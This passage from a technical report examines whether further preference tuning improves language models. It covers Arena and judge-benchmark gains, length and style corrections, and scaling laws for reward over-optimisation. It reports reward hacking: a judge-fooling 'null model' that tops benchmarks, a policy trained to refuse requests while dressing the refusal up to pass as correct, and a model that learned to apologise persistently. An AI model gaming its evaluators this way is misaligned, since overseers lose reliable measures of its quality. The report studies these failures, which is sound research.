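NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct shows how much a model's standing can depend on style. NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, on scores from its own reward model. That reward model ranked first on RewardBench at the time, with 94.1%. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* interprets this as identifying the answer people prefer 94% of the time. The best reward model on PPE's real votes reached only 67%, so RewardBench's pairs must be far easier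 to judge.

The model card, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct* (2024), reports large gains on all three automatic benchmarks:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | After NVIDIA's further training |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 55.7% | 85.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 38.1% | 57.6% |
| MT-Bench | 8.22 | 8.98 |
| Average answer length on MT-Bench | 1,729 characters | 2,200 characters |

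With these scores, the model ranked first on all three on 1 October 2024, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ranked lower with human voters. On 24 October, it was 9th in the Arena with a score of 1267, and 26th with style control.

NVIDIA's developers expected only that people might prefer the new model's answers, not that it would do better at maths or coding. They said this in the discussion *Metrics compared to 3.1-70b Instruct by Meta*, after a user, ID0M, asked whether the original model was better. At the time, they were testing on Chatbot Arena whether people preferred the new model's answers.

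Later leaderboards allow a comparison of three further-tuned models with their starting points. The June 2025 figures below come from Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the Arena table, and the January 2026 figures come from LMArena. The last column shows each model's gain on Arena-Hard, converted into rating points with the Elo formula for comparison.

| Further-tuned model | Lead over starting model, June 2025 | Lead, January 2026 | Lead implied by Arena-Hard |
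|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO | 24 points | 14 points | 129 points |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 21 points | 4 points | 262 points |
| Athene-70B | 44 points | 29 points | 241 points |

In June 2025, Chatbot Arena voters preferred all three models to their starting points, with expected win rates of 53% to 56%. The models' gains on Arena-Hard imply leads five to twelve times as large. This conversion is rough because Arena-Hard uses different prompts, opponents and scoring, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. The next section considers other explanations.

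The further-tuned models had no more votes in January 2026 than in June 2025, so their leads shrank because the analysis changed. The 2026 scores seem to include style control, since their ranking of older models is close to the style-controlled ranking in the earlier table. For example, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly behind GPT-4o mini in April 2025 on scores without style control, but well ahead of it in 2026.

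If so, style explains most of Nemotron's lead. Its remaining 4 points are within the sampling error, so there is no clear sign that voters prefer its answers when length and formatting are equal. The SimPO model's 14-point lead is just outside the sampling error, and Athene-70B kept about two-thirds of its lead. Athene's result is the strongest of the three, but it is unclear what kind of training produced it, as the previous section notes.

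These cases are weaker evidence than the PPE experiment because developers choose which models to enter and have little reason to submit one that failed to improve. If Frick and colleagues had entered only their best model, readers would have seen a gain of 38 points without learning that four other labellers produced no gain.

All three models date from 2024, and no comparable blind vote has covered newer further-tuned models. By January 2026, the leaderboard's top model was 210 points ahead of the SimPO version of Gemma, which corresponds to a win rate of 77%. It is unknown whether voters would notice the effect of further tuning on a model that strong.

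### What casual votes can and cannot show

A vote on Chatbot Arena has some advantages over an automatic benchmark. Voters ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted from the answer. Their questions are also varied. In PPE's set of 16,038 votes, only 55% of the prompts were in English, about a third counted as hard and 16% involved maths. Thousands of people vote, so a policy cannot learn the quirks of a single judge.

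An Arena vote records a first impression. People who ask for a medical explanation or code will often choose an answer before checking whether it is correct, and may be unable to check it. Frick and colleagues note that people do not always prefer the correct answer. Further tuning that made a model more persuasive but slightly less accurate could therefore raise its Arena score. Votes on short exchanges also give little information about faults that appear only with regular use, such as repetitive phrasing or a habit of agreeing with the user.

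Averages can also hide disagreement between groups. If 70% of casual users prefer longer answers and 70% of professional programmers prefer shorter ones, the overall rating depends on how many of each vote. A model tuned towards that rating would suit the larger group better.

A version tuned to please voters may differ from the one people can use, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes LMArena's statement that Meta's Arena entry was a version customised for human preference. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the publicly released version to the leaderboard, where it was joint 48th by June.

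In an interview that Willison also quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the released model had no such tuning and ranked lower for that reason. He argued that benchmarks like the Arena often don't reflect how ordinary people use Meta's products. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in playing down a poor ranking. Meta did not say how it had tuned the Arena version, so the case does not test reward-model labels, but it shows that a developer may decide against releasing a model with a higher Arena score.

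To find out whether further tuning makes a model more useful, researchers would need to measure how well people do real tasks with it. For instance, programmers could work for a week with either the original model or the further-tuned one, without knowing which, while researchers counted finished tasks and errors found later. Such a trial would cost far more per participant than an Arena vote, but it could detect whether people prefer a model's answers even when those answers help them less.

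## Can automatic judges be trusted to measure the gain?

Automatic judges often rank unrelated models in much the same order as human voters do, but they can greatly overstate how much a model improves from training on a reward model's labels. The main worry is that the reward model and the judge both give higher scores for the same superficial features, so training raises the judge's score without making the answers more useful.

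### Do reward models and judges share tastes?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Four reward models, three general language models acting as judges, and human annotators then chose between the plain and exaggerated versions.

The exaggerated features had a slightly negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) but a positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The clearest preference shared by reward models and judges was for vague answers. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs, and judges differed most from people on vagueness and length. But reward models and judges differed on flattery. Judges chose flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time, while people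 and reward models both chose them about 50% of the time.

Some of these preferences come from the training data. In the dataset used to train all four reward models, annotators picked the answer with lists or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. Preferences can also come more directly from another model. According to Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, most popular preference datasets in 2024 used a model such as GPT-4 to pick the better answer, so the chosen answers tended to resemble GPT-4's own. A reward model trained on those labels learns some of GPT-4's preferences, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

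People may also like the style that this training produces. Starling Beta's developers applied PPO to another organisation's chat model. Starling Beta wrote longer answers than that model and rose ten places on Chatbot Arena.

### Correcting for length

The regression behind AlpacaEval 2's length control, which the first section outlined, has three parts. For a tested model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, Dubois and colleagues fit

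$$P(m\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The θ terms are the models' general strengths. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, sd(Δ) is its standard deviation, and φ_m is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term accounts for how easy or hard each instruction is for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction without the length term.

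Suppose the strength terms total −0.5, φ_m is 1, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.76, so the predicted chance that the judge prefers the longer answer is 56%. Without the length term, it would be 38%.

The correction removes most of the benefit of asking for longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also moved three open models down eight places each on the leaderboard. All three have PairRM in their names, which suggests that PairRM labelled their training data. Dubois and colleagues note that open models tuned with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings, as one would expect if their developers had been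 exploiting the judge's bias towards longer answers.

The correction can miss some of the length effect. Dubois and colleagues fit φ_m separately for each model, so the estimate depends on comparing a model's unusually long answers with its short ones across instructions. If further tuning added the same amount to every answer, it would create no such variation, and the formula would count the benefit of length as general strength. Real answers vary enough in length that this problem is only partial. It also matters little for the SimPO version of Llama 3, whose answers were slightly shorter than the original's.

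Length control also doesn't correct for a judge's other preferences. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes PPO-trained models that scored highly on the length-controlled benchmark but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", and warns against trusting the scores blindly.

### Correcting for formatting and tone

Style control, which the previous section used, applies the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds length and three formatting counts to the Bradley–Terry regression behind the Arena ratings. For models A and B,

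$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k\propto\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}$$

In this formula, *f* is the amount of feature *k* in each answer, γ_k is the feature's effect on voters, and β is a model's rating, not a penalty strength. Dividing by the sum makes the comparison proportional, so a 20-token difference counts as tiny between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but large between answers of 40 and 20.

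| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length matters most to voters. Lists seem important only when the regression omits length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. When the regression includes all four features, GPT-4o mini falls from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rises from 16th to 10th.

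This regression corrects ratings based on human votes, so it does not correct AlpacaEval 2's judge, although Dubois and colleagues point out that their own formula could also include more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji counts and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to cover some of the tone that the original four features miss, but the regression still would not correct for jargon, flattery or vagueness.

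Style control can also remove too much. A worked explanation makes an answer to a maths question both longer and better, and the regression may attribute part of that improvement to length. A style-controlled score is therefore an imperfect measure of substance, and some of the gain that style control removes may be real. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and hoped to run randomised trials.

### How judges weigh style against correctness

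Judges may still prefer style to accuracy when their instructions mention both. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge rated each answer on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness before giving an overall verdict, but they did not tell it how to weight the five. Across the tested models, most of them versions of Llama 3 8B, the overall score correlated with the style score at 0.999, completeness at 0.96, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. These are averages over four judges, which agreed closely about style.

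The correlations do not give the weights directly. One judge produced all the ratings together, so an answer it liked overall may have received high marks for style as a result. A second experiment avoids this problem. Feuer and colleagues altered every answer from their best-scoring model in one respect and measured the fall in its score:

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
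| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is somewhat unequal because the sarcastic version changes the whole answer, while the wrong version changes only one fact. The judge, GPT-4o mini, may also have missed some of the errors. Either way, a model that is confidently wrong loses little on a benchmark.

Feuer and colleagues then asked whether preference optimisation improves anything besides the judge's verdict. They assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, about 152,000 questions in all, and grouped the results under world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They tested Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning on each of three datasets, and again after DPO on UltraFeedback:

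| Supervised dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 | 4.3 to 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 | 18.0 to 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 | 9.2 to 13.8 |

They also compared five preference losses on the UltraChat model and reported only very small effects on everything except the judge's score. That is mostly right, but ORPO lowered the UltraChat model's safety score by almost 5 points, and DPO raised the Magpie model's by 5.

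The starting models had no earlier preference training, so these results apply to a first round of such training. SOS-Bench uses questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't measure whether an explanation is clearer or an essay is better organised. The results show that Arena-Hard scores can double or triple while measured knowledge and instruction following barely change, but they don't show whether people would find the answers more useful.

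### Answers that fool the judge

A judge can also give high scores to worthless answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text to every question. They designed the text to confuse GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, without using the benchmarks' own questions.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
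|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control raised the null model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 above its raw value of 76.9%, because the model's text was short. Fixed responses that simply claimed to be accurate and complete, however, had win rates below 1%.

An ordinary further pass is very unlikely to produce such a text, because the reward model can only choose among answers that the instruct model already writes. The attack shows that a high score doesn't prove an answer is good, but it provides little evidence of how often normal training exploits a judge.

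However, a policy can learn to deceive a judge through training alone. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on scores from a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it scores, which they had trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b. The resulting policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark, and ranked above much stronger models such as o4-mini. It did so by refusing the user's request and presenting the refusal so that the judge accepted it as correct.

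This was a further pass on an instruct model. The deception worked on the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, even though it had no part in the training, so evaluating with a different judge gives only limited protection. The conditions were extreme compared with an offline DPO pass. Training ran for up to 1,200 updates of 1,024 responses each, the policy generated new responses throughout, and there was no KL penalty. Reading a few dozen of the answers would have revealed the problem.

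### Judges and related models

If a judge favours models that learned from it or from related models, that bias could also inflate the measured gain from a further pass of preference optimisation. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained Mistral 7B model on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then used both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge the two copies against each other.

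Their score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own "student" exceeds the two judges' average for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. They calculate this for both students and take the mean.

| Relation between the judge and the training data | Average score |
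|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative of the judge wrote them | 2.8% |
| Judge only labelled preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to a further pass. At an average win rate of 50%, a score of 5.2% means a student wins about 53% of comparisons under its own judge and about 47% under the other. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, the score was 2.7%. This favouritism seems too small to explain further-pass gains of 10 to 28 points.

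However, the method can only detect differences between judges. If GPT-4o and Gemini both give higher scores to a student that uses headings, this shared preference cancels out when their scores are compared. The DPO result therefore rules out a large preference by a judge for its own student, but it does not rule out preferences that most judges share.

Much of the leakage comes from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style while keeping the content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a related bias in reward models, whose scores had weak but statistically significant correlations with how closely a text resembled particular language models' writing.

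### Why a high correlation can mislead

The best argument for automatic judges is that they rank models much as people do. Across 38 models with Chatbot Arena ratings, length-controlled win rates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the voters' ratings, up from 0.94 without the length correction. This is strong evidence that the benchmark measures something voters care about, since a judge that responded only to superficial style would be unlikely to reproduce their ranking.

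The correlation depends on which models are compared. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports correlations of 0.82 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.86 for Arena-Hard on nine models. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena scores for eight leading models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports 0.905 between Arena-Hard and the style-controlled Arena ranking for 23 models.

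One reason for the variation is the spread of quality. Suppose that a judge's score is a model's true rating plus an independent error caused by the judge's tastes:

| Set of models | Standard deviation of true ratings | Standard deviation of errors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated models | 100 points | 20 points | 0.98 |
| Several versions of one model | 10 points | 20 points | 0.45 |

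The judge is equally flawed in both rows, but its errors hardly affect the ranking in the first because the models differ so much in quality. In the second row, the errors are larger than the differences in quality the judge has to detect.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested this with real models. They compared only pairs with similar Arena ratings, leaving out pairs so close that the voters' ranking was uncertain. Agreement between the benchmarks and the voters fell sharply. They note that researchers often use these benchmarks to compare similar models, such as checkpoints tuned from the same model.

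For a further pass, the errors are probably not independent either. Training favours answers that the reward model scores highly, so any biases it shares with the judge push the error in one direction. If a pass added 20 points of quality and 80 points from shared bias, the measured gain would be 100 points. This would barely lower a correlation across models. If a judge ranked 38 models perfectly except for one placed ten places too high, the rank correlation would still be 0.988.

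The human votes in the previous section fit this account, since voters preferred three further-tuned models to their starting points by far less than the models' Arena-Hard gains implied. Most large gains in judge scores probably reflect real improvement, but the scores are a poor guide to how large the improvement is or how versions tuned on different labels rank.

### Do newer judges shrink the gains?

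Newer judges have lost some of the old biases and kept others. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers with essentially the same content, which a fair judge should call a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias.

| Judge | Longer answer | Answer with markdown |
|---|---|---|
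| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The order of the answers hardly affected any of the automatic judges. Markdown might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while every automatic judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is very small, but the gap is wide for most of the automatic judges.

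These results may help explain why measured gains vary with the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline gain on AlpacaEval 2 was much smaller under GPT-4o, the least biased judge in Soumik's table, than under GPT-4 Turbo. On Arena-Hard, Li and Xu measured a larger gain with Llama 3.3 70B, which favours long answers and markdown, than with GPT-4 Turbo, but on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 they measured a smaller one. The judges differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive. The extra gain from online training remained large even under GPT-4o.

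Better prompts can improve a judge without retraining it. Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through a list of criteria and judge each pair in both orders, which raised its agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench questions by 11.5 points. Other researchers change the training. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) rewards a judge for choosing the better answer despite added superficial cues that are misleading. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly trained reward models on added examples in which the exaggerated answer loses, but this reduced disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

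Using a panel of judges helps reduce favouritism. When Llama 3 70B was the only judge in *Decentralized Arena* (2025), it ranked itself first and the closely related Llama 3.3 70B second. Using many models as judges produced a ranking that had a 0.95 correlation with Chatbot Arena. But a panel cannot average away a preference that nearly all its members share, such as the preference for markdown in four of Soumik's five judges.

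Current models may be harder for judges to rank than older ones. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared judges' rankings of models such as o1 and GPT-4.5 with Chatbot Arena's and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.48, which varied somewhat with the choice of opponent model. This means the rankings agreed on about 74% of model pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Kendall's tau is usually lower than the rank correlations above for the same data, but 0.48 is still far from close agreement.

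A direct test of the gains from further tuning would have a third model rewrite the answers of an instruct model and its further-tuned version in plain prose of equal length, then compare the judge's verdicts before and after rewriting. Li and colleagues' rewriting experiment shows that this is practical. If the gain remained, it would be hard to attribute to formatting or length. If it disappeared, human readers would need to check whether the rewriting had also removed what made the better answers clear.

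## When does fitting the reward model stop helping?

Training a language model to score higher on a reward model stops helping when the training mostly favours responses that the reward model overrates. In simulations, the true quality of responses rises at first and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. A larger reward model or more preference data delays the fall. When researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further by reinforcement learning, the best results came after 50 to 80 updates.

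### Measuring the fall with a stand-in for people

Some failures are easy to spot. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

A gradual decline is harder to detect, because researchers would need reliable human judgements at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used the gold model to compare pairs of responses from a supervised policy, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score, which counts as the truth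 in the simulation.

They optimised by best-of-*n* sampling, which does not change the policy's weights, and by reinforcement learning with PPO. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a very small proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sensible answer about potholes. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts.

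### Where the curves peak

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score, measured from the initial policy's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β describes how quickly that benefit erodes, whereas in earlier sections β was the penalty strength. Each method has its own α and β. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

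Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*. For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log *d* − β. Solving for *d* and substituting back gives

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\quad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta};\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\quad R^*=\beta\,d^*_{\text{RL}}$$

With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. The gain over the starting score is 0.80 at that point, but the best of 5 already gains 0.56 and the best of 16 gains 0.72. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a gain of 0.90, and falls back to its starting value by 148 nats.

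Stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late, whatever the values of α and β. At half the peak distance, best-of-*n* has 75% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning has about 85%. At twice the peak distance, best-of-*n* has none of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning has about 61%.

Larger reward models have a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depends on the reward model's size, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the smaller β. In the example, reducing β from 0.20 to 0.17 moves the peak from 20 to 49 nats and raises the maximum gain from 0.90 to 1.18. More preference data also improves the gold score and reduces over-optimisation, though the trend is less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on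 the same ones did not.

The scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. It gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher score.

These curves are an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the gap between proxy and gold scores. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. The share of any increase in the proxy score that is real is then

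$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If true quality and the reward model's noise have equal variance, half of the increase in reward is real improvement. This noise makes optimisation less efficient but never lowers quality. Quality can fall only if errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model continues to reward length beyond the point where it helps.

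The simulation probably understates the problem in one respect, because its gold and proxy models are language models of the same family and may resemble each other more than either resembles a person. It also does not directly measure what happens in a further pass of preference optimisation, because all of its policies started from supervised fine-tuning.

### The same rise and fall in DPO

DPO can over-optimise even though it does not optimise a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss stops pushing a pair of responses apart once the chosen one leads by a set margin. They tried seven penalty strengths for each loss, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries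 with those in the dataset.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, the best result often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model drifted furthest, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B model was more robust, and with IPO its win rate showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula fits these results well when GPT-4's win rate replaces the gold score. The best-of-*n* formula fits about equally well, so the data show a peak but not the exact shape of the curve.

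The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so both can lose probability to responses that no labeller has seen. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three losses moved substantial probability to unseen responses.

For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the training accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate, so researchers need an outside measure of quality to decide when to stop. Adding a length correction to the loss did not prevent over-optimisation.

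When a reward model supplies the labels, the drift towards unseen responses comes on top of the reward model's own mistakes.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If the reward model fails because the policy has moved away from its training data, researchers can collect new comparisons and retrain it. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this would help. Suppose *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, the distances add up, and every new reward model has the same α and β. The total gain is then

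$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Retraining the reward model over *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the gain. In the example above, three rounds would increase the gain at 20 nats from 0.90 to 1.88. If the reward model is frozen, this term is absent however many rounds the researcher runs.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model in a simulation based on AlpacaFarm's instructions. The policy was a supervised Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the gold reward model had 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled pairs of its answers. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on the labels, then optimised the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL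 penalty. They ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

Over-optimisation shrank with each round. After the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model, but with retraining it stayed positive even at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

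The researchers varied three parts of the procedure:

- **Preference data.** Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest comparisons, or a sample of fixed size from all rounds, still clearly improved on a single round.
- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or the weights of the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one. Combining them helped more when each had 160 million parameters, and then came close to the results of pooling the data.
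- **Starting policy.** Restarting from the supervised model in every round was the most robust choice. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a mixture of the last policy's weights and its own starting weights allowed steady improvement, but did not catch up with restarting.

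Part of the improvement may come from the amount of data rather than its freshness. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had four times as many comparisons as in the first, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance. However, the version that used only the newest comparisons also improved, even though its dataset never grew. A further control would be to train one reward model on 4,000 comparisons, all from the supervised policy.

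Restarting also discards the previous policy's progress, so each round can gain only what one run of optimisation achieves. Wolf and colleagues expect that mixing weights might eventually match or overtake restarting, particularly with larger reward models.

### Starting from a model that has already been tuned

An outside researcher can restart from the checkpoint before a released model's first preference training only if the developer has published that checkpoint. Otherwise, further training must start from the tuned policy, which was the least robust choice in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. But their policies had trained for thousands of steps with almost no penalty, whereas a developer normally tests many checkpoints and releases a good one. A released model should therefore be much less over-optimised than theirs.

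The gain also depends on how far the model's responses are from those the new reward model was trained on. Suppose the developer's first round moved the model a distance of 3 on the reinforcement learning curve in the example, using a reward model with the same faults as the new one. If distances add up, a further move of 2 would raise the gold score by only 0.05, compared with 0.72 for the same move from the supervised model.

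A different reward model may do better, because its errors differ from those the first round has already exploited. Many public reward models have also been trained on instruct models' answers, which may resemble the policy's responses more closely than a supervised model's answers would. But this doesn't guarantee that they score the policy's responses accurately. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues described in the fourth section, reward models trained only on other models' responses were the least accurate on the policy's own.

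An offline pass is less risky than online training in one way, because every chosen response is one the instruct model already writes. But the declines Rafailov and colleagues measured also happened offline, within a single pass.

Some direct evidence suggests that over-optimisation can begin early in a further pass on an instruct model without soon ruining it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO on scores from ordinary reward models built on the same model. The policy was best after 50 updates in a simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, and after 80 with reward models trained on real preference data. When they continued the simulation to three times the best number of updates, many responses were still good, with small oddities such as excessive formatting.

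### Stopping early and limiting drift

In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A stronger penalty should then help if training would otherwise pass the peak, and reduce the gain if it would not. Published results fit this. When Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained a supervised version of Gemma 2 2B with PPO (*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, 2025), raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but raised the win rate. When Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further (*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, 2026), raising the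 penalty from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the improvement over the original model.

Early stopping needs a measure other than the reward model's score, because that score usually keeps rising. A small set of human comparisons at several checkpoints would be the most direct measure. A language-model judge is cheaper but may share the reward model's biases.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient. The reasoning is that a high score is suspect if a tiny change to the policy would destroy it, as when a particular layout confuses the reward model. The gradient penalty steers training towards policies whose scores are stable under small changes, and it produced higher win rates than a KL penalty, according to a GPT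 judge. The proof assumes that responses vary continuously, which text does not, and the method does not protect against a fault that raises the scores of a broad range of similar responses.

They also found that periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy improved results on a summarisation task. A reset only weakens the penalty under the exact formulas in the second section, but in real training it also led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. This is mildly encouraging for a further pass, which normally begins with such a reset.

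### Reshaping the reward

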